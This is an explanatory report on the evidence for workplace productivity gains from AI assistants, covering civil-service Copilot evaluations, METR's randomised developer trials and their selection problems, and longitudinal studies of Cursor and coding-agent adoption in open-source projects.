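In the randomised study, workers with Copilot did not use the time they saved to produce significantly more documents. They finished documents written with colleagues about 14% sooner, counting from the first edit, but there was no such change for documents they wrote alone. They also gained 1.4 hours a week of what the researchers call concentration time, which means blocks of at least half an hour in the working day without email. Those blocks could include work on a spreadsheet or a walk. The researchers could not see the content of any work, so they could not judge its quality.

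Staff mostly say they spend the time they save on other work. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users who saved time said this, and about 60% said they used some of it to improve their work or plan ahead. Interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade also mentioned training sessions and lunchtime walks. Rising demands can absorb the time too. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), which draws on a survey of 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and the EU, identifies higher expectations from senior management as one source of these demands.

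Denmark has unusually good records for checking whether such savings reach pay or working hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including office clerks, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records. Users reported saving 2.8% of their working hours on average, about an hour in a 37-hour week. A difference-in-differences comparison of workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not showed no effect on earnings or recorded hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

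The March 2026 revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, follows the records to the end of 2024 and rules out effects larger than 2%. It reports that 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and that between 8% and 17%, depending on whether their employer promoted chatbots, had taken on entirely new tasks because of the chatbots. Some of these new tasks produce something useful, such as new drafts and ideas, but others, such as checking the AI's output or writing rules for its use, are extra work that comes with having the tool.

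Output could still have risen despite these results, because a salaried clerk who gets through 3% more work in the same contracted week will have the same recorded hours and, at least until the next pay negotiation, the same salary. But the findings do rule out the common practice of multiplying the minutes saved by an hourly wage and calling the result a financial gain. The employer's wage bill is unchanged, so any gain has to come from what people did with the time.

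Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, asked 5,512 Korean workers about both time and output. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average. They also rated their current output against a value of 100 for the period before they had AI. Time saved and change in output were almost uncorrelated (0.008), so workers who saved more time did not report producing more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly take the gain as leisure on the job, doing the same work with less effort and more breaks. Workers who saved more time were also more satisfied, even when their output had not changed.

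Users may plausibly have spent the saved time on leisure, particularly where a job has a fixed amount of work, but the evidence for this is weaker than the near-zero correlation suggests. Both measures rely on people's memories, and random errors in either would pull the correlation towards zero. The correlation also doesn't measure the average change in output, so it would still be zero if AI raised everyone's output by 10% regardless of how much time they saved. The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, which seems too little to account for most of a 3.8% cut in working time.

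### "No gain found" and "no gain"

The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Copilot found no robust evidence that time savings were improving productivity. The department explained that this was "not a key aim of the evaluation" and that it had collected little data on it. Six colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in the people who had it, but nobody counted what either group produced, so the evaluation could not have detected a 10% rise or fall in output.

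A study is evidence of no gain only if it would have detected one. In the randomised study, the 95% confidence interval rules out even a one-minute reduction in the average worker's weekly meeting time, so the researchers can be confident that access to Copilot did not reduce it. For document completion time, the interval runs from about 10% faster to 5% slower, so Copilot may well have helped, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether it did.

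The output of policy advisers is hard to count because their work differs from week to week. The output of staff who process cases is easier to count, but the Department for Work and Pensions trial covered only central office staff, not frontline workers such as those in its Jobcentres.

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 300 licences to randomly chosen staff, which created one half of a randomised trial. It could have completed the trial by randomly choosing a similar number of staff to go without a licence and comparing how many briefings and replies the two groups finished. It could also have had a sample of that work marked by the same blind method it used for the 11 people it observed.

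## Software developers who misjudged their speed, then would not work without AI

A randomised trial like the one the Department for Business and Trade left half finished needs people who will agree to work without the tool. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has twice asked software developers to do this. In early 2025 the developers agreed, and AI slowed them down although they believed it was speeding them up. By early 2026 so many disliked working without AI that the researchers no longer trusted their estimate of AI's effect.

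### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do.

Each developer listed tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it would not help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed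 and 110 without. The tasks took about two hours each on average.

The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not make them look productive merely by raising the number of commits or lines of code. AI can raise either number without getting more work done, for example by writing wordier code. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI. That difference could be chance, but measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a gain.

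The developers recorded their own active time on each task, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25%, close to the 24% shown by the developers' own times.

The main analysis adjusts for difficulty, using the forecasts as a guide:

log(time) = α + β · (AI allowed) + δ · log(forecast time without AI)

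As in Microsoft's study of resolution times, e^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. That ratio was 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The unadjusted gap was 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed were, by chance, somewhat harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so AI is unlikely to have saved time in this setting, but the slowdown could have been very small.

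### Good timekeeping and a bad counterfactual

| Source | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers' estimate was wrong by 39 percentage points, even though they had timed the work themselves. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who believes AI cut the time by 20% must believe the task would have taken 149 minutes by hand, since 119 is 80% of 149. The developer knows exactly how long the assisted work took but overestimates the unassisted time by about half. Civil servants who kept diaries of their Copilot use also had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, so carefully timing their assisted work would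 not have prevented this error.

An evaluator cannot correct other surveys by subtracting 39 points, because that figure comes from 16 people in one unusual setting. Other workers may misjudge their speed by more or less, or in the other direction.

The developers were better at judging which tasks suited AI than how much time it saved. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. An employer could therefore use staff estimates to choose which tasks to time first, even if the estimates are inaccurate.

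### Why they kept using a tool that slowed them down

The developers were free to ignore AI, so it should not have slowed them down if they had noticed the loss and wanted to work as fast as possible. Yet in a sample of 44 recorded tasks where they could use AI, they used it on about 84%. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the five factors most likely to have contributed to the slowdown. Developers who thought AI was saving them time would have had little reason to stop using it.

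Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it felt easier. One said that work with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 11 of the 16 developers (69%) kept using Cursor. The researchers doubt that misjudged speed alone explains this and think the developers were getting some real value from the tool. The trial estimated that 12 of the 16 were slower with AI, so at least 7 of the 11 who kept using Cursor were in that group. These individual estimates are rough because some developers completed only a handful of tasks, but the overlap is large enough to show that continued voluntary use is weak evidence of time saved.

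Taking part in the trial may have encouraged some of the AI use, as several developers said it sometimes led them to use AI where it was unproductive. The paper's text reports no clear difference in slowdown between developers who used AI as normal and those who were experimenting or using it as much as possible, but a chart caption says the second group slowed down more. If the caption is right, part of the slowdown came from the kind of experimenting that novelty encourages.

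The recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible on screen. Checking and cleaning up took about 9% of their time and waiting about 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the result away and doing it by hand.

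### Was the tool simply unfamiliar?

Only 7 of the 16 developers had used Cursor before, so inexperience is an obvious explanation for the slowdown. The researchers gave everyone basic training and then tested the explanation in several ways:

- Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not.
- Leaving out each developer's early AI-allowed tasks, up to the first eight, made little difference.
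- Developers did not clearly improve over their first 50 hours with Cursor.
- Those who worked in similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it.

These tests make clumsy early use an unlikely cause, though each divides an already small sample. They provide much less evidence about long practice. In the published analysis, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared, a second developer reported more than 100 hours of experience before the trial, rather than the smaller number originally given. That developer had been slower with AI, and including both brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

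Becker and colleagues also point out that someone who works with AI for years may get worse at working without it. A trial would then record a time saving from AI because the person had become slower without it, even if their speed with AI had not improved.

The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers already knew how to do. They had years of unwritten knowledge about their projects that the AI lacked. The researchers therefore warned against applying the result to newer projects or unfamiliar code, where the same tools might have saved a lot of time. They also expected better models to change the result even for these developers.

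### Eighteen per cent less time, not eighteen per cent more

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. It used the same task-by-task coin flip with 57 developers, ten of them from the earlier trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026).

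| Group | Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Later experiment, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Later experiment, new recruits | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR's post calls the second result "a speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the phrase is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, appears to have made this mistake, since it describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged. The estimate had moved by 37 percentage points, from a slowdown to a speedup.

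Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects another misreading, found in posts that announced a proven 18% productivity boost. Both of the later confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup is also not a clean before-and-after comparison, because the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second covers only the ten who returned.

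### How refusal shrinks an estimate

The coin flip still worked in the later experiment. What changed was which people and tasks reached it.

An increasing share of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they had chosen. Some declined to take part in METR's study. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% told METR they had left out some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand.

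Suppose two developers have ten tasks each, and every task takes 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts three of the first developer's tasks to 20 minutes and doesn't change the time for the other seven. It cuts six of the second developer's tasks to 20 minutes. The second developer refuses to join the experiment. The first joins but withholds two of the three tasks that AI speeds up.

| Tasks counted | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Saving |
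|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks of both developers | 2,000 | 1,280 | 36% |
| All tasks of the first developer | 1,000 | 760 | 24% |
| Tasks the first developer submits | 800 | 720 | 10% |

An experiment would correctly find that AI saves about 10% of the time spent on the submitted tasks, but that is less than a third of what it saves the two developers overall. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for tasks that enter an experiment, but it cannot measure the saving on tasks that people keep out.

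The example assumes that developers know where AI helps them. METR's evidence is that they *expect* large gains on the work they withheld, and the 2025 trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. However, developers in that trial could pick out the tasks where AI did relatively well, and the later data show the same tendency. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a time saving of 6% across all tasks. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So withholding the most promising tasks probably did lower the estimate.

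It is harder to say how much the missing tasks and developers change the estimate. TFD tried a rough scenario in which half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect and does not present 20% as its best guess. But the scenario uses only gains observed in the experiment. If many of the missing tasks are ones that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2, a 90% saving, then 20% is too low.

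Lower pay probably made the selection bias worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, and people who find unaided work slow or unpleasant need more money to accept it. Some refusals in the second experiment may reflect the lower rate rather than a stronger attachment to AI. METR's interviews and surveys suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the pay and the tools changed at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

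Some developers also did not finish the tasks that the coin flip assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. If people abandon unaided tasks that turn out to be long and tedious, the average time for the remaining ones is too low, and AI appears to save less time than it does. In the 2025 trial, developers left 7 tasks unfinished in the no-AI condition and 6 in the AI condition, a difference too small to matter much.

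Recorded task times were less reliable when developers ran several agents at once. For example, a developer might have two tasks that would each take an hour by hand, set an agent to work on each, and finish both within the same hour. AI has halved the total time, but if the developer records an hour for each task, it will seem to have saved nothing. If they record only the ten minutes they spent typing and checking on each, it will seem to have saved 83%. Many developers did unrelated work while an agent ran, which made accurate records even harder to keep. The study also randomised one task at a time, so it was poorly suited to detecting any benefit from doing several together.

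METR (2026) concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound for these developers, because the main problems push the estimate down. Conversations with participants also persuaded the researchers that AI was helping more in early 2026 than a year before, though they call the data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase. They note that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

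### Attachment before and after the gain

Developers' strong attachment to AI is poor evidence of a productivity gain in 2025 or 2026. After the 2025 trial, most developers kept using a tool that had measurably slowed them down, and one said they would probably not join another such study because they did not want to give up AI on half their work. By 2026 more developers were reluctant to work without AI, and it had very probably started to save time. But their reluctance does not prove the saving, because developers had also been reluctant when AI was slowing them down.

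Developers' refusal to work without AI also weakens the comparison, because it removes the only measurement that could show whether they were right to prefer AI. An employer that waits until nobody will work without its assistant can end up with high usage, confident staff and no baseline. Timing the work before introducing the assistant would avoid the refusals, because developers would have nothing to give up yet.

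### Three times as fast, worth perhaps twice as much

Because experiments had become harder to run, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers. It published the results in May as *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked three questions about how much more value they produced with AI, and the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

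The two can differ because people take on work that AI has made easy, such as building an interactive dashboard that hardly matters to the project. Similarly, some civil servants generated images only because they had Copilot.

METR has reasons to think even the value figures are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result, though they may also have overcorrected for it. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. The researchers inspected public work by two of them and were confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others gave descriptions that did not fit what the researchers knew of AI agents' abilities. One seemed to be getting an impressive amount of work from agents, and the remaining two gave too little detail to judge.

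The respondents' median estimate for March 2025 was a gain of 1.3 times in value, but in METR's trial, which was under way that month, developers with AI worked at about 0.84 times their unaided speed. The people and the measures were different, so this does not show that the respondents were wrong, but it is another reason to be cautious about their estimate of 2 times for 2026. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

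The median survey respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR regards this as weak evidence because it had to estimate the salaries with an AI model and the answers varied enormously. An employee's willingness to pay is also a poor measure of output when the employer receives most of the benefit, and some of the 29% may reflect the value of a less tiring day.

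### Estimating the missing hours from transcripts

Another approach is to have a language model estimate how long work would have taken without AI. A researcher at METR took 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code by seven colleagues in January 2026. One model summarised each transcript, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output by hand. The researcher divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The resulting ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

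Both halves of that ratio have weaknesses. If a colleague spent 20 minutes reading output without typing, those minutes might not count toward the time with AI, which would exaggerate the saving. The researcher checked the model's estimates against 34 human ones. The model's were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too long. Several staff also estimated their own savings for a few days, and all their estimates were lower than the model's. People's own estimates had been far too generous in 2025, so the model's even higher ones are not a reassuring substitute.

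The researcher calls the factors a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because they cover only the tasks that people brought to AI. Suppose someone spends four hours coding with AI at four times their unaided speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, a factor of 2.5. But if their day before AI was also four hours of coding and four of meetings, that same day's work would now take five hours, a factor of only 1.6. The first figure is higher because it includes the extra coding they chose to do once AI made it faster.

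*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) builds this distinction into a simple model of how people divide their time. The gain is smallest on a worker's old mix of tasks and largest on the new mix, and the gain in value lies between them. The gain on the new mix overstates the gain in value most when the mix is full of "Cadillac tasks", which would have been slow to do by hand and are not worth much. One METR employee reviewed eight finished pieces of code, and tasks the employee would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time to do the work by hand.

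A large speedup on individual tasks can produce a much smaller gain in total output. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) starts from an estimate that tasks done with Claude take 80% less time, making them five times as fast. If such tasks make up about 11% of work, a standard economic formula gives a gain in total output of 0.11 × ln 5, or a little over 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because people use Claude for the tasks that suit it best. Epoch AI, a research institute, also treats its similar estimates, made with AI judges, as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

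### Newer measurements

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, and noted that others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that the new code is, line for line, as good and as concise as the older code. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt this, because developers there produced more code per forecast hour with AI but took longer to finish.

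METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking at results instead of hours. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks. This approach avoids the problem of developers who will not work without AI, but it describes a whole company's progress, so it cannot show which staff or uses of AI contributed.

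The most recent experiment avoids the problem of developers refusing to work without AI by giving it to everyone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, and had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

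Since everyone had the same task, nobody could withhold the tasks where AI helps most, and since everyone had a capable model, few had reason to refuse. However, the pilot has no group working without AI. It shows how much faster people were with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6 on one task chosen by the researchers, but not how much Opus 4.6 had already sped them up. That comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to pay for a newer model, but not to one deciding whether its assistant is worth having at all.

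## Open-source projects whose gains from Cursor faded after two months

METR's trials timed single tasks, so they can't show whether a team that speeds up in its first month with AI is still faster in its sixth. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed whole open-source projects for months after they adopted Cursor, the AI code editor that most of METR's developers had used. The projects produced far more code in the first month and somewhat more in the second, but after that the gain was no longer significant.

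The eSentire logs recorded use but not output. In this study, the researchers, all at Carnegie Mellon University, could see every change to the code but very little about who was using Cursor, so it is hard to tell whether the tool stopped helping or people stopped using it.

### Dating adoption from a settings file

GitHub, which hosts the projects, does not record which editor a developer uses. But Cursor users can save instructions for the AI in a project file called .cursorrules, and the project's history keeps the date of every change. Hao He and colleagues took the first change to a Cursor settings file as the date of adoption. They found such files in 3,306 projects and kept 806 that had at least 10 stars (bookmarks from other GitHub users), which removes most homework and toy projects. Most of the 806 adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The median project had three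 contributors.

The file shows that someone on the team tried Cursor, but not that the others did or that anyone kept using it. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, studied settings files for 12 AI coding tools in companies' private projects and found that teams saved 73.8% of them once and never changed them. An untouched file may therefore belong to a team that uses Cursor every day or to one that dropped it within a week. The Cursor estimates average over both kinds of team, as the effect of access did in the Alibaba experiment. If Cursor raised output by 30% while people used it, and half the projects stopped, the average gain would fall to about 15% even though the tool worked as well as before.

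The researchers compared the adopters with 1,380 projects that never adopted Cursor during the study. Like Microsoft's researchers, they matched on propensity scores, based on each project's age and its activity in the previous six months and earlier. They also required matched projects to share the same main programming language. The groups still differed somewhat. At adoption, the Cursor projects averaged 496 days old and their matches 681.

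### Why different starting dates mislead an ordinary regression

Difference-in-differences is simple when every group starts on the same day, but these projects adopted Cursor on dates spread over more than a year. The traditional method is a regression that adjusts for each project's usual level and for each calendar month, then estimates one average effect of having the tool. It partly uses early adopters as a comparison for later ones.

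For example, two projects that would each make 100 commits a month without Cursor might each make 160 in their first month with it and 100 a month after that.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A, adopts in month 2 | 100 | 160 | 100 |
| Project B, adopts in month 3 | 100 | 100 | 160 |

In month 2, A rises by 60 while B stays level, so comparing them gives the correct effect of 60. In month 3, B rises by 60 while A falls by 60 because its burst has ended. Using A as the comparison for B then gives an effect of 120, twice the true effect. If A's gain had been growing instead, the comparison would have understated the effect. Econometricians call comparisons like this "forbidden comparisons", and the regression mixes them with valid ones. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), a study of Java projects, forbidden comparisons accounted for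 10.8% of the weight.

He and colleagues avoided the problem with an imputation estimator, which works out what each project would have done without Cursor and compares that with what it did. The expected outcome for project i in month t is:

expected outcome = μᵢ + λₜ + Γ · Zᵢₜ

Here μᵢ is the project's usual level, λₜ is the change shared by all projects in that calendar month, and Zᵢₜ holds changing features such as the project's age and number of contributors. The researchers estimated all of these only from months in which a project had not adopted Cursor, so a burst of activity after adoption could not distort the comparison. If a project normally makes 40 commits a month, and projects without Cursor are 10% busier this month, the expected number is 44. If the project makes 66, the estimated effect for that month is 50%.

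Averaging these gaps by months since adoption gives a curve over time since access, measured for projects instead of people. Before adoption, the curve should lie near zero, because a gap there would mean adopters were already pulling away before they had the tool. Cursor adopters passed this test. After adoption, a curve that stays high indicates a lasting gain, and one that returns to zero indicates a fade. Every project had adopted by March 2025 and the data run to August, so the first five months of the curve include late adopters, whereas the third-month estimate for Security Copilot lost them.

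### A burst of code and a disputed loss of quality

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month they made 15% more commits. After that, neither measure showed a significant gain.

The researchers also ran SonarQube, which checks code for likely bugs, security weaknesses and poor structure. They counted its warnings and recorded its complexity score, which rises as code becomes harder to follow. Both went up after projects adopted Cursor and stayed up. Repeating the analysis with two other estimators gave quite different averages.

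| Average effect after adoption | Imputation (main result) | Ordinary regression | Each month's adopters separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 3% more* | 18% more | 1% fewer* |
| Lines added | 29% more | 83% more | 54% more |
| Code warnings | 30% more | 18% more | 10% fewer* |
| Code complexity | 42% higher | 26% higher | 4% lower* |

*\*Not significant at the 5% level.*

The ordinary regression errs in the directions expected from the two-project example. Its estimates are larger than the main method's for commits and lines, where the effect faded, and smaller for warnings and complexity, where it lasted.

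An average can misrepresent an effect that fades. The 29% gain in lines comes almost entirely from the first month. Projects had about 5.6 months of data each after adoption, and a one-month rise of 281%, the peak estimate, followed by no gain would average about 27% on the researchers' logarithmic scale. A manager who read the 29% as a steady benefit would expect extra code months after the gain had ended. For commits, gains of 55% and 15% followed by no gain would average about 11%. The actual average was 3%, so commits probably ran somewhat below the expected level in the later months.

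All three methods show a burst of new code, but their results on quality differ. The method that treats each month's adopters separately found no rise in warnings or complexity. He and colleagues suggest that its groups were too small to detect one. Noise doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because the method's standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals with upper limits of about 14% more warnings and 20% more complexity, well below the widely quoted main estimates of 30% and 41%. The researchers advise caution about the quality results, and that caveat should accompany the two estimates.

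Both quality measures are also codebase totals, so they tend to grow whenever the code does. In a separate model that controlled for codebase size and past trends, Cursor had no effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%. Much of the extra burden therefore came from having more code to maintain.

### Could quality problems have slowed the work?

He et al. propose that the early burst of development left code that was harder to change, and that this slowed later work. Software engineers call such accumulated problems technical debt.

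Complexity and slow work can each affect the other, and a busy month can change both, so a correlation between them would not show that complexity slows a project down. The researchers therefore applied the generalised method of moments, which uses a project's complexity two and three months earlier to isolate the part of its current complexity that recent events could not have caused. They then tested whether that part predicted fewer new lines of code in the following month.

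A 1% rise in complexity led to about 0.7% fewer lines added the next month, and a 1% rise in warnings led to about 0.6% fewer. Such debt appears to slow projects down, if the older values used in the method are otherwise unrelated to the current month's unexpected changes.

But the effect of this debt is too small to explain the fade. In the same model, using Cursor nearly tripled the number of lines added. He et al. calculate that complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel that gain. The 42% rise in complexity they measured would cut new lines by only about 22%. They accept that debt alone probably did not end the gains after two months. If complexity hardly rose, as one of their three estimators suggests, debt explains even less.

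### Lost interest, new projects and longer hours

The researchers' other explanation is a cycle of excitement, frustration and abandonment. Developers try Cursor on work that suits it, such as quick prototypes, then find it weaker on complex bugs and existing code, and stop. Part of this is a novelty effect, but some of those who stop will have judged correctly that the tool wouldn't help with their next task.

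He and colleagues tested for abandonment by keeping only the months after adoption in which somebody edited the Cursor settings. In those months the gains in output remained, which suggests that part of the fade came from people who had stopped using the tool. However, the test is biased towards that result, because any month with a settings edit is one in which someone was working on the project, and developers may well update the AI's instructions just as they start a large piece of work.

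Saved conversations show use more directly. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, studied 1,240 open-source projects whose developers stored their chats with AI coding assistants alongside the code. Commits containing a chat log fell from 32.8% of all commits in the first month after adoption to 16.1% by the sixth and 4.4% by the twelfth. Some developers may have kept using AI but stopped saving the chats, but the drop is steep enough to make declining use a serious possibility.

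Another possible explanation is that many of these projects were new. In 632 of the 1,240, the first chat took place before the project appeared on GitHub or at the same moment. A new project often gets much of its code in its first weeks, with or without AI, so a burst followed by a decline may be its normal course. The Cursor projects were also younger than their matches, although the estimates adjust for age. However, Fang and colleagues also saw a short burst and then a decline in 114 more established projects, which were 3.5 years old on average. They had no comparison group of projects without AI, so they can't tell how much of the burst or the decline came from the assistant.

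An established project can also have a burst of activity unrelated to Cursor. A developer about to build a large feature may set up Cursor that same week, and the estimated gain would then include work that was coming anyway. Dating adoption by a commit makes this more likely, since it guarantees some activity in the month of adoption. He et al. repeated the analysis using only months with at least one commit, then only months with at least ten, and found a weaker version of the same pattern.

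Finally, volunteers may have worked longer hours while the tool was exciting, but neither study recorded hours. The researchers did not have the data needed to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Use of Cursor after month two | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Quality problems slow the work | Steady | Projects whose complexity rose most slow down most, and recover after a clean-up |
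| People stop using it | Falls | Those who continue keep their gain |
| People work longer while it is new | Steady or falling | Hours return to normal, while output per hour stays the same |
| Adoption coincided with a burst of work | Steady or falling | Similar projects without Cursor show the same burst when they start something large |

The most useful record missing from the study is each developer's use of the tool by month. An employer usually has that already and could also find out how many hours they worked, so it is better placed than the Carnegie Mellon researchers were to explain why gains faded among its own staff.

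### Newer agents and longer gains

Members of the same group repeated the study with agents that write whole sets of changes and submit them as pull requests (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*). They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent, which mostly came in spring and summer 2025. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI coding tools, commits rose by 36% on average and lines added by 77%. The gain was largest in the first month, but lines added stayed at least 49% above the expected level in each of the next six.

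Commits in 117 projects that had already used AI code editors rose by 16 to 28% for about three months, then fell to about 35% below the expected level by the sixth month. These monthly figures are rough because there were so few projects and only 73 matches. Across both groups, warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%, according to the same imputation estimator that gave the higher estimates of both for Cursor.

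The lasting gain in the larger group may partly reflect how projects were selected. The researchers included only projects with at least ten pull requests by agents, to ensure more than trivial exposure. Like Microsoft's minimum of 200 uses of Security Copilot, this threshold excludes teams that gave up early, which are the most likely to show a fade.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, tested whether the fade appears in a company. They studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that run from a text command window, in the week of 5 January 2026. They used the output of engineers who never used either tool to predict what this group would have produced without the tools. Over the next 115 days, the group had 24% more pull requests merged (accepted into the shared code) than predicted.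 The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that chance could explain. The same method showed no effect when tested with a false start date in October 2025, as expected.

This is good evidence that a gain can outlast two months. The group was fixed in January, so engineers who later gave up still counted, unlike the teams missing from the study of agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues attribute the contrast with Cursor to better tools and to tracking individual engineers instead of projects. The setting probably matters too. In the Cursor study, Hao He and colleagues had predicted that company mandates and managers might keep people using a tool that volunteers would drop. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the gain could have shrunk by a third or more between February and April, and the data end after four months. Murphy-Hill's team works for Microsoft,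 which owns GitHub, and acknowledges that this may have shaped the study.

### When more code is only more activity

Every result so far in this section counts commits, lines or pull requests, and an AI tool can raise all of these without anyone getting better software. Lines are the weakest measure. In the projects Fang and colleagues studied, only 43.6% of the files changed in AI-related commits contained source code. The rest included documentation, settings and automatically generated files. In the Cursor projects, lines added roughly quadrupled in a month when commits rose by half.

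*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed even more detailed activity logs from 800 users of JetBrains code editors, half of whom used the company's AI assistant. From October 2022 to September 2024, the number of characters AI users typed per month grew by an average of 587 each month, compared with 75 for non-users. Deletions, including undos, grew by 102 a month for AI users and 7.6 for non-users.

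The extra keystrokes could mean that AI users were getting more done, or that they were correcting and discarding more of what the assistant produced. The logs don't show which, and the researchers describe typing as a measure of only one part of productivity. The logs also can't show whether use faded, because the researchers chose AI users who had opened the assistant in every month from April to October 2024. The growth they measured includes 18 months before that period, so some of it may come from people who were already becoming more active.

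In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how far gains in code carried through to finished products. They used GitHub records and Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers, and compared each new AI user with a similar developer a year earlier. After developers adopted agents that work under supervision, such as Claude Code on their own computer, lines of code rose by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases (packaged versions of the software) rose by only 20%.

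The researchers explain the shrinkage with bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, combine it and decide what to ship. In their model, if the amount of code reaching a stage is multiplied by A and the human effort there stays the same, that stage's output is multiplied by:

[θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

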